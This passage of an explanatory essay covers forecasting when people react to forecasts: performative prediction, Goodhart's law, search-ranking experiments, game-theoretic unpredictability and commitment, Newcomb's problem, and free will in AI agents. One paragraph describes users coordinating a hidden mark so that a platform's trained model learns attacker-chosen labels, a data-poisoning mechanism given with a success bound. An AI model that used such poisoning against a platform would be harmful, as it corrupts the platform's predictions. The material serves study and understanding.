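$$\text{actual support} = 0.4 + 0.3 \times \text{forecast support}$$

If the pollster publishes a forecast of 50%, the candidate gets 55%. If she publishes 55% instead, the candidate gets 56.5%, so the forecast is still wrong. She needs a forecast $F$ for which $F = 0.4 + 0.3F$, so $F = 0.4/0.7$, or about 57.1%. A forecast like this, which comes true after people have reacted to it, is called a fixed point.

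She could also find it by trial and error, if she can publish a forecast every week and voters keep reacting the same way. If she starts at 50% and publishes each week's result as the next forecast, the results are 55%, 56.5%, 56.95% and so on. Each step removes 70% of the remaining error.

A correct forecast can still have a large effect on the election. Suppose the candidate would get 50% of the vote if no forecast were published, and 57.1% if a forecast of 57.1% were published. A private forecast of 50% and a public forecast of 57.1% would both be correct, but the public one would gain her 7.1 points. Anyone who only compared the public forecast with the result would think the pollster had simply measured public opinion well.

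A pollster who doesn't mind being wrong has even more control. By choosing a forecast between 0% and 100%, she can set the candidate's vote share to any value from 40% to 70%. In a two-candidate race, any forecast below a third makes the candidate lose.

### When is there no correct forecast?

Simon's argument is easiest to follow as a drawing. In a square, the forecast runs along the bottom and the actual result runs up the side, both from 0% to 100%. The two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right. Another line shows the result that each forecast would produce once people react to it, so it runs from the left edge to the right edge. If that line is unbroken, it must meet the diagonal at some point, and a forecast at that point comes true.

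This works for underdog effects as well. If actual support is 0.8 − 0.6 × forecast support, a forecast of 50% is correct.

A forecast that stays accurate after people hear it may not exist if their reaction jumps, as it does for the voter who always does the opposite of what the slip of paper predicts. Forecasting a probability instead of a definite choice doesn't help with Bob the rebel. If we plot his actual probability of acting against the forecast probability, his line runs along the top of the square and drops straight to the bottom at 50%. It never touches the diagonal, where the forecast and actual probabilities are equal, so no forecast is accurate for him.

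A crowd of rebels can be easier to forecast than a single rebel. Imagine that 1,000 people will each go to a beach only if the published forecast of the turnout is below a personal limit, and that their limits are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. A forecast of 30% brings out 70% of them, and a forecast of 50% brings out 50%. Each person still switches abruptly between going and staying home, but at a different forecast. The total therefore changes in steps of one person, or 0.1 percentage points, which is probably too small to matter to a forecaster. If everyone had the same limit as Bob, the total would jump between 0% and 100%.

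*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved model economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) argued that in most cases where forecasts are self-defeating, at least one correct forecast exists in principle.

When people react to a forecast, more than one possible forecast can turn out to be correct. If a respected economist predicts that 2% of a bank's customers will withdraw their savings this week, 2% may do so. If he predicts 90%, customers who would have stayed may rush to get their money out first, and 90% may be correct too. He can't choose between the two forecasts on accuracy alone, though the bank would survive the 2% withdrawal and not the 90% one.

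### Patterns that break when people use them

A supermarket might sell three times as much coffee in weeks when coffee is half price. If it made that price permanent, weekly sales would probably fall short of that level, because some of those customers were stocking up for the weeks between offers.

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas made a similar argument about government policy, which is now known as the Lucas critique. A pattern that economists observe under one policy may not hold under another, because people take the policy into account when they decide what to do.

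The standard example is inflation and unemployment in the United States. In 1961 unemployment was 6.7% and inflation about 1%. By 1969 unemployment had fallen to 3.5% and inflation had risen to about 5.5%. Governments seemed able to lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, perhaps partly because the inflation surprised people. A firm that sees its own prices rise may think demand for its products has gone up and hire more staff, but if it expects all prices to rise, it has no reason to. In 1975 unemployment was 8.5% and inflation about 9%. Oil had also become far more expensive by then, so we can't conclude from these figures that changed expectations were the only cause.

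Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, reached a related conclusion in 1975. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody relies on it for control. He was writing about the money supply, and Britain soon provided an example. In 1980 the government set a target of 7% to 11% for the annual growth of one measure of money, to bring down inflation. The measure overshot the target by a wide margin, yet inflation fell from 18% in 1980 to under 5% in 1983. The overshoot happened partly because banks had been avoiding earlier controls by arranging loans in ways that the measure didn't count. When those controls ended, much of this lending came back into the figures.

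Both problems are worst for forecasters who only extrapolate from what people did before. Asking what people want can help, as it did on Yudkowsky's drive to the airport, because people often want the same things after a policy changes. The supermarket's customers want cheap coffee whether the offers are occasional or permanent.

Researchers who study "strategic classification" forecast in this way. Suppose a bank uses a score $f$ to decide who gets a loan. A person with details $x$ changes them to whichever $x'$ maximises

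$$f(x') - c(x, x')$$

where $c$ is the cost of the change. If the score counts open credit cards against applicants, some will close a few cards before applying. In the usual model, this doesn't make them any more likely to repay the loan, so the number of cards becomes less useful for predicting who will.

This approach usually assumes that everybody is perfectly rational. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that this assumption produces sudden jumps in behaviour that often don't occur in reality. Adding some noise to people's responses gives more robust conclusions about stable forecasts, much as varied limits did for the crowd at the beach.

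### Models that change their own data

Perdomo and colleagues applied the old question about public forecasts to machine learning. A company trains a model on data about people and uses its predictions to make decisions. People change their behaviour in response, so the next set of data is different. Engineers often deal with this by retraining the model on the new data, which changes behaviour again.

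Let $\theta$ stand for the model's settings and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from using it. If $\ell(Z;\theta)$ is the model's error on a piece of data $Z$, then its average error after people have reacted, called its performative risk, is

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that it produces:

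$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error once people had reacted to that other model:

$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

These can be quite different, though they sound almost the same. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast, and the same equations can describe a school. Suppose half the pupils are strong and half are weak. If the school forecast a 50% chance of passing an exam for every pupil, 70% of the strong pupils and 30% of the weak ones would pass. But teachers put more effort into pupils they expect to pass, so a pupil's real chance rises by 2.5 points for every 10 points the forecast is above 50%, and falls by 2.5 for every 10 points below.

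| Forecast for strong / weak pupils | Share who pass, strong / weak | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% / 30% | 75% / 25% | 0.190 |
| 76.7% / 23.3% | 76.7% / 23.3% | 0.179 |
| 90% / 10% | 80% / 20% | 0.170 |

The second row is stable because its forecasts come true. The third is optimal, although its forecasts are off by ten points. Exaggerating the forecasts makes the results more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. It also makes more of the weak pupils fail.

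If the school instead retrained its model on each year's results, its forecasts would move back towards the stable ones. After forecasting a 90% pass rate for the strong pupils, it would see 80% pass and publish 80% as the next forecast. The following year 77.5% would pass, and the forecast would keep falling towards 76.7%.

Retraining doesn't always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model if

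$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

$\varepsilon$ measures how far the data can shift when the model changes by a given amount. $\gamma$ is the least the error function curves as the model's settings change, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the function's slope can change with the settings or the data. So retraining works when people react mildly and the error has a well-defined lowest point. Each round then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. For the pollster, with squared errors, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.3, which is why each week's error was 30% of the last.

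Suppose instead that each extra point of forecast support lowers the candidate's actual support by 1.5 points, and that a forecast of 50% would be correct. If the pollster starts by publishing 52%, the result is 47%. Publishing 47% gives 54.5%, and publishing 54.5% gives 43.25%. Each time she publishes the latest result as her next forecast, she moves further from the correct one. If an outcome responds to the forecast as Bob does, retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 for ever.

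Even when retraining settles on a stable model, that model may not be a good one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data gives no reason to change them. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model's error can be far above the lowest possible.

### Understanding people or making them easier to predict

A forecaster can therefore reduce errors in two ways. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, call them learning and steering. Learning means predicting people better as they are now. Steering means changing them so that they are easier to predict. If $R(\varphi, \theta)$ is the error of a new model $\theta$ on the data that the old model $\varphi$ produced, then

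$$PR(\theta) = \underbrace{R(\varphi,\theta)}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{R(\theta,\theta) - R(\varphi,\theta)}_{\text{steering}}$$

Suppose the school has been publishing forecasts of 70% for its strong pupils and 30% for its weak ones. On last year's results, forecasts of 90% and 10% would have had an error of 0.21, worse than the 0.19 of the forecasts it used. A school that learned only from its data would therefore never switch to them. But if it did switch, pupils' results would change, and the error of the new forecasts would fall from 0.21 to 0.17.

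A forecaster can steer people's behaviour without exaggerating. Hardt and colleagues suggest that a video platform could make audiences more predictable by rewarding creators for making consistent videos. It could also recommend addictive videos to keep people watching.

How much a company can gain by steering depends on how much it can change what people do. Hardt and colleagues call this performative power and define it as

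$$P = \sup_{f} \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \mathbb{E}\big[\text{dist}(z(u), z_f(u))\big]$$

where $U$ is the group of people, $z(u)$ describes person $u$ now, and $z_f(u)$ describes what the person would be like if the company took action $f$. So $P$ is the average change that the company's most influential available action would cause. Like empowerment, it depends on what the company could do, whether or not it does it.

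Steering can reduce the company's error by at most $4L_zP$, where $L_z$ measures how sensitive the error is to changes in people's data. If $P$ is zero, the company can't benefit from steering and might as well just learn.

Competition can remove a company's power to steer people. In a simple model in *Performative Power*, two companies that offer interchangeable services have no such power, because people can switch between them. A monopoly has more, especially if it can tailor its decisions to each person. In another of the paper's models, many companies share the same population and each has little influence alone, so they end up close to a stable model. If they colluded, they would have as much power to steer people as a monopoly.

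### Moving a search result

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured part of this power for search engines. They wrote a browser extension that rearranged search results before people saw them. For each search, it randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, or hid elements such as adverts and shopping boxes. The delay was about 40 milliseconds, too short to notice.

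The extension collected 56,971 clicks from 85 people between September 2023 and January 2024. The researchers discarded clicks from each person's first four days, in case knowing about the study affected their behaviour. They also discarded clicks where the extension hadn't reliably identified the results. That left 45,625 clicks, almost all on Google.

Google's first result normally got 43% of clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, it got 24%, so it lost about 44% of its clicks. When the extension moved it down two places, it lost more than half. The largest drop was 66%, between pages where the result was first with no adverts or shopping boxes and pages where it was second and they were present. The researchers could measure this drop only for the 3.2% of clicks where Google would have shown a shopping box.

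People responded to quality as well as position, since Google's own first choice got more clicks in the top position than other results did when the extension put them there. But whichever result was at the top got the most clicks on average. So if a search engine put the second-best result first and then checked which result people clicked most, its ranking would seem right. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe this kind of echo chamber.

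The participants were people the researchers trusted and had contacted personally, so they may not have been typical. However, during its case against Google for favouring its own shopping service, the European Commission found a similar effect in Britain for a drop of two places. The Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

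Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the 66% figure to estimate how much of a rival shopping site's traffic Google could influence. They assume that 80% of the site's visitors from search engines come through Google, that 70% of those arrive while the site is one of the top two results, and that the average effect is four-fifths of the maximum. This gives 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%. Most of these inputs are assumptions, but the calculation shows that a company needs both a large share of the traffic and a strong effect on each visitor to have much influence.

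### Do recommendations make people more predictable?

The search experiment shows that a platform can steer people's clicks. It doesn't establish the stronger claim that platforms make people easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues show only that a company with enough power could benefit from making people more predictable.

An experiment on Spotify, which David Holtz and colleagues reported in 2020, gives the claim some support. Some users got podcast recommendations based on their music listening, while others got podcasts popular with people of a similar age and background. The personalised recommendations increased podcast listening by about 29% but reduced the variety of podcasts the average person listened to by about 12%. Someone who sticks to fewer kinds of podcast is probably easier to predict from past listening.

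But variety across all the listeners rose by about 6%, so a forecaster who knew nothing about a particular listener might have found it harder to guess what they would play. Narrower listening could also result from learning rather than steering. If you like history and the app finds you a good history podcast, you may stop trying comedy podcasts even though your tastes haven't changed.

Researchers could test this better by giving one group personalised recommendations for a year and another group none, then turning the recommendations off and comparing how accurately a program predicts each group's choices from the same amount of past data. If the first group were still easier to predict, the recommendations would probably have changed how people choose as well as what they were shown.

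People can also steer the platform. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a group of users who agree to put the same hidden mark in their videos and give them all the same label, so that a model trained on the videos learns to connect the two. If a fraction $\alpha$ of users take part, and a fraction $\xi$ of ordinary videos already contain the mark, then the chance that the model gives a marked video the label they want is at least

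$$1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\xi$$

This assumes the platform has fitted the best possible model to its data. If 1% of users join in and the mark otherwise appears in one video in 10,000, those users succeed at least 99% of the time. So a platform that learns very well from its users gives a small group of them a reliable way to control its predictions.

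## When several agents try to steer events, who gains from being predictable?

Who gains depends on how far the agents' aims conflict. If one agent can win only what the other loses, the more predictable one tends to do worse. If a clash would hurt both of them, the one whose next move is obvious often gets its way.

### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, Anna and Ben each put down a coin at the same time. If the coins match, Ben pays Anna £1. If they don't, Anna pays Ben £1.

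| Anna's winnings | Ben plays heads | Ben plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Anna plays heads | £1 | −£1 |
| Anna plays tails | −£1 | £1 |

Suppose Anna plays heads with probability $p$. She wins $2p - 1$ pounds a round on average if Ben plays heads, and $1 - 2p$ if he plays tails. If Ben knows $p$, he will choose whichever is worse for her, so the most she can be sure of is

$$\min(2p - 1,\; 1 - 2p) = -|2p - 1|$$

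The average payoff she can guarantee herself is highest, at zero, when $p$, her probability of playing heads, is 1/2. If she plays heads 60% of the time, Ben can play tails every round, and she will lose an average of 20 pence a round.

Choosing between actions at random with set probabilities is called a mixed strategy. Anna needs the randomness as well as the right proportions, because if she plays heads half the time by alternating, Ben will soon win every round. The program that guessed which key Aaronson's students would press next was right about 70% of the time, so it would have won an average of about 40p a round from them.

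If Anna chooses at random, she and Ben both break even on average, whatever Ben does. If she notices that Ben plays heads 70% of the time, she can win an average of 40p a round by always playing heads, but that makes her predictable too. When both play 50/50, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

### Serves and penalties

Tennis players face a similar problem when they serve. In *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, Walker and Wooders (2001) give a made-up example in which the server aims left or right and the receiver leans one way or the other. The server's chances of winning the point are as follows.

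| | Receiver leans left | Receiver leans right |
|---|---|---|
| Serve to the left | 58% | 79% |
| Serve to the right | 73% | 49% |

A server who always goes left wins 58% of points once the receiver catches on, and one who always goes right wins 49%. To find the best mixture, let $x$ be the share of serves to the left and make the receiver's two options equally good:

$$0.58x + 0.73(1 - x) = 0.79x + 0.49(1 - x)$$

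This gives $x = 0.533$, and the server then wins 65% of points whichever way the receiver leans. So in this example, being unpredictable wins the server at least seven more points in every hundred. The receiver's best mixture is to lean left two-thirds of the time, which holds the server to 65% of points on either side.

We don't have a table like this for real matches, and nobody can see which way the receiver has decided to lean. But the theory still predicts that servers should win equally often whether they serve left or right, and Walker and Wooders could test that. If serves to the left won more points, the server ought to use them more, until the receiver started to expect them.

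Walker and Wooders watched videotapes of ten matches between top men, nearly all finals of major tournaments. They analysed each server separately on each side of the court, giving 40 cases and 3,026 first serves to the left or right. Servers won 64% of points after serving left and 65% after serving right. The two rates differed significantly at the 5% level in only one of the 40 cases, and chance alone would produce about two. The test could miss modest mistakes, though. If every receiver in the made-up example leaned left half the time instead of two-thirds, the test would detect the mistake only 58% of the time with this much data.

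The players were less good at being random. They switched sides too often, as people usually do when they try to produce a random sequence. A receiver who noticed could have gained a little by expecting a switch. (Some switching might make sense, if a receiver who has just returned a serve from one side is better prepared for another like it.)

*Nash at Wimbledon*, by Gauriot, Page and Wooders, later examined nearly half a million serves from over 3,000 matches. Men's win rates fitted the theory very closely, and women's somewhat less so. Higher-ranked players fitted it better.

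Penalty kicks in football fit better still. The kicker and goalkeeper must each choose a side at almost the same moment. In *Professionals play minimax*, Palacios-Huerta (2003) found that players' chances of success were statistically identical whichever side they chose, and that their choices didn't depend on their previous ones.

Amateurs do much worse. In an experiment by Barry O'Neill, 50 people played a card game 105 times each against a fixed opponent. When Walker and Wooders applied their tests to his data, ten players had significantly different win rates for different cards, where chance would produce two or three. Thirteen switched cards significantly too often. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008), in *Experientia Docet*, brought professionals into the laboratory to play a game with the same structure as one they faced at work. The professionals played very close to the equilibrium,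 but college students didn't. So it seems people can learn to be unpredictable, but it takes a lot of practice against opponents who punish mistakes.

A tennis spectator who can't guess where the next serve will go can still expect the server to win about 65% of points, just as someone who can't predict Kasparov's chess moves can still expect him to win.

### Who gives way?

Suppose Anna and Ben drive up to opposite ends of a narrow bridge. Each can go or give way.

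| Value to Anna, Ben | Ben goes | Ben gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Anna goes | −10, −10 | 1, −1 |
| Anna gives way | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the game of chicken, two drivers, Anna and Ben, each choose whether to go or give way. If neither knows what the other will do, in one equilibrium each goes 10% of the time. Each then gets an average payoff of −0.1, and they crash in one of every hundred meetings on average. But if Ben can see that Anna's brakes have failed, he will give way, and she gets 1. Anna therefore benefits from being unable to stop, as long as Ben knows she can't.

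The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that, in bargaining, the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, and an enemy who knows this may decide that the ground isn't worth fighting for. To work, the commitment has to be visible, hard to undo, and made before the other side commits itself. If two drivers on a collision course have both lost their brakes, being predictable won't save them, because neither can give way.

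In some games, commitment helps both sides. Suppose Anna and Ben want to meet for lunch, at a café near her office or one near his. Each values meeting at the café near their own office at 2, meeting at the other café at 1 and not meeting at 0. If they choose independently, in the mixed equilibrium each goes to their own café two-thirds of the time, so they meet only 44% of the time and each gets 0.67 on average. If Anna texts "I'm at my café and my phone is dying", Ben will go there. She gets 2 and he gets 1, so both do better than 0.67.

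Threats are harder to make credible, because carrying them out usually hurts the person who made them. In Schelling's example, two people are in a rowing boat and one refuses to row. If the other says "row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the first probably won't believe it. But the other can start rocking the boat, so that it might tip over even if neither of them wants it to. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance.

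Suppose the lazy passenger counts rowing as a loss of 1 and drowning as a loss of 100. He should start rowing once the rocking creates more than a 1% chance of capsizing. The person rocking the boat gains by giving up some control over the outcome, but only if the passenger can predict that the rocking will continue until he rows.

### Moving first and being watched

Moving first and being seen to do so helps a player in the game of chicken but hurts in matching pennies, where Ben wins every time if he sees Anna's coin before he plays his own. Anna would lose nothing by announcing that she is about to toss her coin, as long as Ben doesn't see how it lands before he plays.

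Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir (2010) showed that this holds much more generally. In their model, a leader commits to a mixed strategy, and a follower sees the probabilities but not the resulting action, then chooses a best reply. With two players, and setting aside complications about ties, the leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the game where both move at once, because the leader can always commit to the equilibrium mixture and may find a better strategy.

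Ticket inspections show how a leader can gain. Suppose a fare is £2 and the fine for not paying is £10. Inspecting a passenger costs the railway £4, and collecting a fine costs another £5.

| Railway's profit per passenger | Passenger pays | Passenger dodges |
|---|---|---|
| Railway inspects | −£2 | £1 |
| Railway doesn't inspect | £2 | £0 |

If the two sides choose at the same time, then in equilibrium the railway inspects 20% of passengers, 80% of passengers dodge the fare, and the railway makes 40p per passenger. If the railway publicly commits to inspecting 21% at random, dodging costs £2.10 on average, so everyone who cares only about money will pay the fare. The railway then makes £1.16 per passenger (2 − 0.21 × 4).

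The railway gains from a predictable policy, but it must keep the individual inspections unpredictable. If passengers knew which trains the inspectors would be on, they would pay only on those. The railway also has to keep inspecting as promised when nobody is dodging fares and inspections look like a waste of money.

Von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more players. Kyle Bagwell showed in 1995 that the advantage of moving first can vanish if the leader can commit only to a definite action and the follower has even a small chance of misreading it. A follower who is certain what the leader will do dismisses any contrary evidence as an error. The leader can then do something else without changing the follower's reply, so the follower shouldn't have been certain.

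### Newcomb's problem

Being predictable can also seem to affect what someone else has already done. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a transparent box contains $1,000 and a closed box contains either $1 million or nothing. You can take the closed box alone or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor put the million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected you to take both.

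Suppose the predictor is right with probability $p$, whichever you choose. Evidential decision theory tells you to treat your choice as evidence about what is in the box. The expected values are

$$\text{one box: } p \times 1{,}000{,}000$$

$$\text{both boxes: } 1{,}000 + (1 - p) \times 1{,}000{,}000$$

Taking one box is better if $p$ is above 0.5005, so the predictor needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. If it is right 60% of the time, taking one box is worth $600,000 on average and taking both is worth $401,000.

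Causal decision theorists reply that you should count only what your choice can bring about. The million is either already in the box or not, and your choice can't change that. If it is there with probability $q$, taking that box alone is worth $1,000,000q$ and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + 1,000$. So you should take both, whatever $q$ is.

Evidential theorists point out that people who take one box tend to leave rich. Causal theorists reply that the predictor set out to reward people it expected to turn down $1,000. The box was already full when those people chose, so each could have had $1,000 more by taking both.

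Causal decision theorists seem right that today's choice doesn't fill the box. But both sides can agree that you benefit from becoming someone who will take one box, if you can do so before the prediction. Suppose you had already signed a contract, before the prediction, to pay a friend $2,000 if you ever took both boxes. You would then want only one, and a good predictor would know that. Signing would help cause the million to be in the box, so a causal decision theorist should sign too. This is the kind of commitment Schelling described, with a predictor in place of an opponent.

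Being unpredictable doesn't help you in Newcomb's problem. Nozick specified that if the predictor expects you to choose at random, it leaves the closed box empty. You also can't defy the prediction as Bob the rebel does, because you don't see it until you have chosen.

A more ordinary case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are stranded in a desert without cash, and a driver offers to take you to town if you will pay him when you get there. Once you arrive, you have nothing to gain by paying. If the driver is a good judge of character, he will take you only if he expects you to pay anyway, so you benefit from being someone who predictably keeps promises.

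### Can two players learn to predict each other?

The predictor in Newcomb's problem doesn't have to consider what you predict it will do. But when two agents, Anna and Ben, each try to predict the other, Anna's best move depends on what she expects Ben to do, which depends on what he expects her to do, and so on.

Agents may still learn to predict each other from experience. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, considered players who play the same game repeatedly. Each knows their own payoffs, starts with beliefs about the other's strategy, updates them by the rules of probability, and plays a best reply to them. If each player's beliefs give positive probability to the strategy the other is actually using, a condition called a "grain of truth", both will eventually predict the course of play accurately and play close to a Nash equilibrium.

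Anna can learn to predict Ben even if she initially gives his true strategy a probability of only one in a thousand. Over the whole game, her forecasts will on average leave her with at most $\log_2 1000$, or about 10, more bits of surprise than somebody who knew his strategy from the start. Because this limit holds however long the game lasts, she can't keep making bad forecasts forever.

It is much harder to make sure that the players' beliefs contain a grain of truth. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player thinks the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until somebody defects, and will then defect forever. The best reply to that belief is another strategy of the same type, so the beliefs contain a grain of truth. But if the players also allow for "tit for tat", which copies the other player's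 last move, the best reply may be a strategy that neither of them has considered. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, explain that this is typical, because a learner of this kind usually has to be more powerful than whatever it is learning about, and two players can't each be more powerful than the other.

### When rational players can't

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) showed that in some games rational players cannot learn to predict each other, whatever beliefs they start with and however they learn. Its example is matching pennies with snacks for prizes. If both coins are heads, Ben buys Anna an ice cream, and if both are tails, he buys her a milkshake. If the coins differ, Anna buys Ben a cola or a bag of crisps, depending on who played heads. Neither knows how much the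 other likes each snack.

Suppose Ben has alternated between tails and heads for ten rounds, and the pattern suggests tails next. Anna therefore plays tails. But if Ben is good at predicting Anna, he expects this and plays heads, so her forecast was wrong. The general argument, for players who think only about the current round, is as follows:

1. If both players predict well, neither can be sure to play one side, because the other would foresee it and choose a reply that makes the first player want to switch.
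2. So at least one player must be about to choose at random.
3. A perfectly rational player chooses at random only if both options are exactly equally good.
4. That almost never happens when the players' tastes can take any value in a range.

For example, suppose Ben values a cola at 1.03, crisps at 1, and losing at 0. He is indifferent only if he thinks the chance of Anna playing heads is 1/2.03, or about 49.26%. After ten rounds the game has about a million possible histories, so Ben could have reached at most about a million different forecasts. The value he puts on cola could be any of infinitely many numbers, and the chance that it makes him exactly indifferent at one of those forecasts is zero.

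The full theorem also covers players who care about the future. It applies to two-player games that are almost zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is very nearly the other's loss, and in which every equilibrium requires players to choose at random among all their options. The exact payoffs must be private and come from a narrow enough continuous range, and players must be able to learn only from each other's actions. Under these conditions, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, in the sense that its bad forecasts never become rare.

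This depends on the players being perfectly rational. If Ben doesn't mind losing a thousandth of a crisp, he can toss a coin whenever the options are nearly equal, and step 3 no longer holds.

Foster and Young also point out that the game may look regular to an outside observer. Suppose each player tallies the other's past moves, assumes the next move will follow the same proportions, and plays a best reply. In games like matching pennies, the long-run share of heads then approaches the equilibrium share. An observer can therefore forecast the total number of heads over many rounds, even though the players keep mispredicting each other's next move.

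### An oracle that tosses coins

Leike and colleagues found a large class of strategies that contains a grain of truth. It includes every strategy a computer program could follow, and the best replies to beliefs about the whole class.

Their method uses a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that players can ask whether a given program will output 1 with a probability above some number. The program can also consult the oracle, so it could check whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0 and then do the opposite. Such a program would defeat an oracle that always gave a definite answer, as the box with two lights does. But the reflective oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly the number in the question. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's answers.

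With an oracle like this, Anna can reason about Ben without endlessly simulating him simulating her. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) say that the 2016 paper didn't state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem fully correctly, and they supply one. In repeated matching pennies, players who know the game and care little about the future eventually play close to 50/50. Each then predicts the other as well as anyone could, but knows only that the other's next coin is about equally likely to be heads or tails.

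Players who don't know what game they are in can get stuck in a losing strategy. In an example from Leike and colleagues, Anna repeats heads, heads, tails, while Ben always plays heads and so loses two rounds in three. He could win every round by playing the opposite of her pattern, but he never tries it because he started out almost certain that if he ever played tails, he would never win again. Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling, in which a player picks one theory of the game at random, weighted by how likely it seems, and acts on it for a while before picking again, which makes players experiment enough to learn.

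None of this contradicts Foster and Young. Wyeth and colleagues explain that their class of strategies can be put in a numbered list, so it doesn't allow payoffs to vary by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle also has enough influence over players' beliefs to make two options exactly equal in value. Nobody could build the oracle, though. A program can approach its answers, but you would never know whether it had run long enough. So these results show that rational players can have consistent beliefs about each other, but not how two people could come to predict each other.

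### The fox and the hare

Real agents are rarely equally good at predicting each other. *The Ammann Hypothesis*, an online essay, gives the example of a fox chasing a hare. The fox tries to predict where the hare will go, and the hare tries to be hard to predict. The essay argues that the fox needs the larger brain, because a very simple process can produce behaviour that only a much more complicated process can predict.

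Suppose the hare has two hidden states, calm and ready, and tosses a mental coin at each step. When calm, it runs straight on, and it becomes ready if the coin lands heads. When ready, it jumps sideways and becomes calm again if the coin lands heads, but runs straight on and stays ready if it lands tails. The fox sees only whether the hare runs straight or jumps.

| Straight steps since the last jump | Chance that the hare jumps next |
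|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 37.5% |
| 10 | 45% |

After $n$ straight steps the chance is $n/(2n + 2)$, which changes with every step. The hare only has to remember which of two states it is in, but to forecast as well as possible, the fox would need infinitely many states, one for each value of $n$.

One reader objected that this example doesn't show much of a gap, because the fox only has to count, and counting to a hundred takes only seven bits of memory. That is fair, but other examples are harder to dismiss. It is easy to multiply two large prime numbers but very hard to recover them from the product. A hare that was good at arithmetic could use a similar trick to produce jumps that no fox had time to work out.

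Another online essay, *more on predicting agents*, suggests that an agent can have a decisive advantage if it can predict another agent that can't predict it. Suppose an agent's moves follow the square numbers, and its opponent can only predict the next move by extending a straight line through the last two. After 1 and 4 the opponent expects 7 and gets 9. After 4 and 9 it expects 14 and gets 16. It will be wrong every time, although an opponent that could extrapolate the curve would predict every move correctly.

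A reader objected that on this view nothing is more intelligent than a random-number generator, because nothing can predict one. Randomness protects an agent from being steered, but it doesn't help the agent steer others. A sheepdog can move a flock into a pen because it knows which way sheep run when it approaches from the left, and the sheep don't know what it is planning. If each sheep ran in a random direction, the dog couldn't steer them, but they would also lose the protection of the flock, and some would probably run into the dog.

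## How predictable are AI agents, and what does their agency do to forecasts?

So far, forecasters have been best at predicting the overall ability of AI systems, worse at predicting how often a particular system will misbehave, and worst at predicting the route an AI agent will take to its goal. An AI agent is usually a language model (a program that learned to write by predicting text) with access to tools such as a web browser or code editor. Someone gives it a task, and it works through many steps, choosing each one based on what happened before.

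### Does it matter whether AI has free will?

Whether an AI agent has free will doesn't matter much for forecasting. Forecasts depend on the agent's aim and its ability to act on it. Free will matters more when something has gone wrong and people ask who is to blame.

List thinks AI systems could have free will. He applies the three conditions he uses for people (acting on goals, having alternatives and controlling one's actions) and asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to think a system meets them. He doesn't try to settle whether any current system meets them.

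One objection is that a computer running a deterministic algorithm can only do one thing next. List replies, as he does for people, that several next steps can be possible at the level of the system's goals and beliefs, even if only one is possible at the level of its circuits. Anyone who rejects this argument for people will reject it for computers too.

Another objection is that language models have no stable beliefs, because they may give different users inconsistent answers. List cites the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who reply that accurate beliefs might well help a model predict text, and that whether it has them is largely an empirical question.

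The chess computer is a harder case for List. It considers every legal move and picks the one with the highest score, which looks a lot like choosing. List denies that it has free will, because we could explain its play equally well with a rule that assigns one next move to each position. But the obvious way to state that rule is "play the move with the highest score", and List concedes in a footnote that this may not eliminate choice. If so, it is hard to say why a chess computer lacks free will but a more complicated AI agent might have it.

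Many AI systems do nothing until somebody prompts them. List compares them to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. He also imagines a drone that watches a coastline for long periods and responds to threats that nobody listed in advance. Such a drone would be taking the initiative in any ordinary sense.

He separates free will from consciousness, so on his account a system could choose freely without experiencing anything. Moral responsibility requires both free will and the ability to think about right and wrong. He finds it plausible that great apes have free will, though they largely lack that ability.

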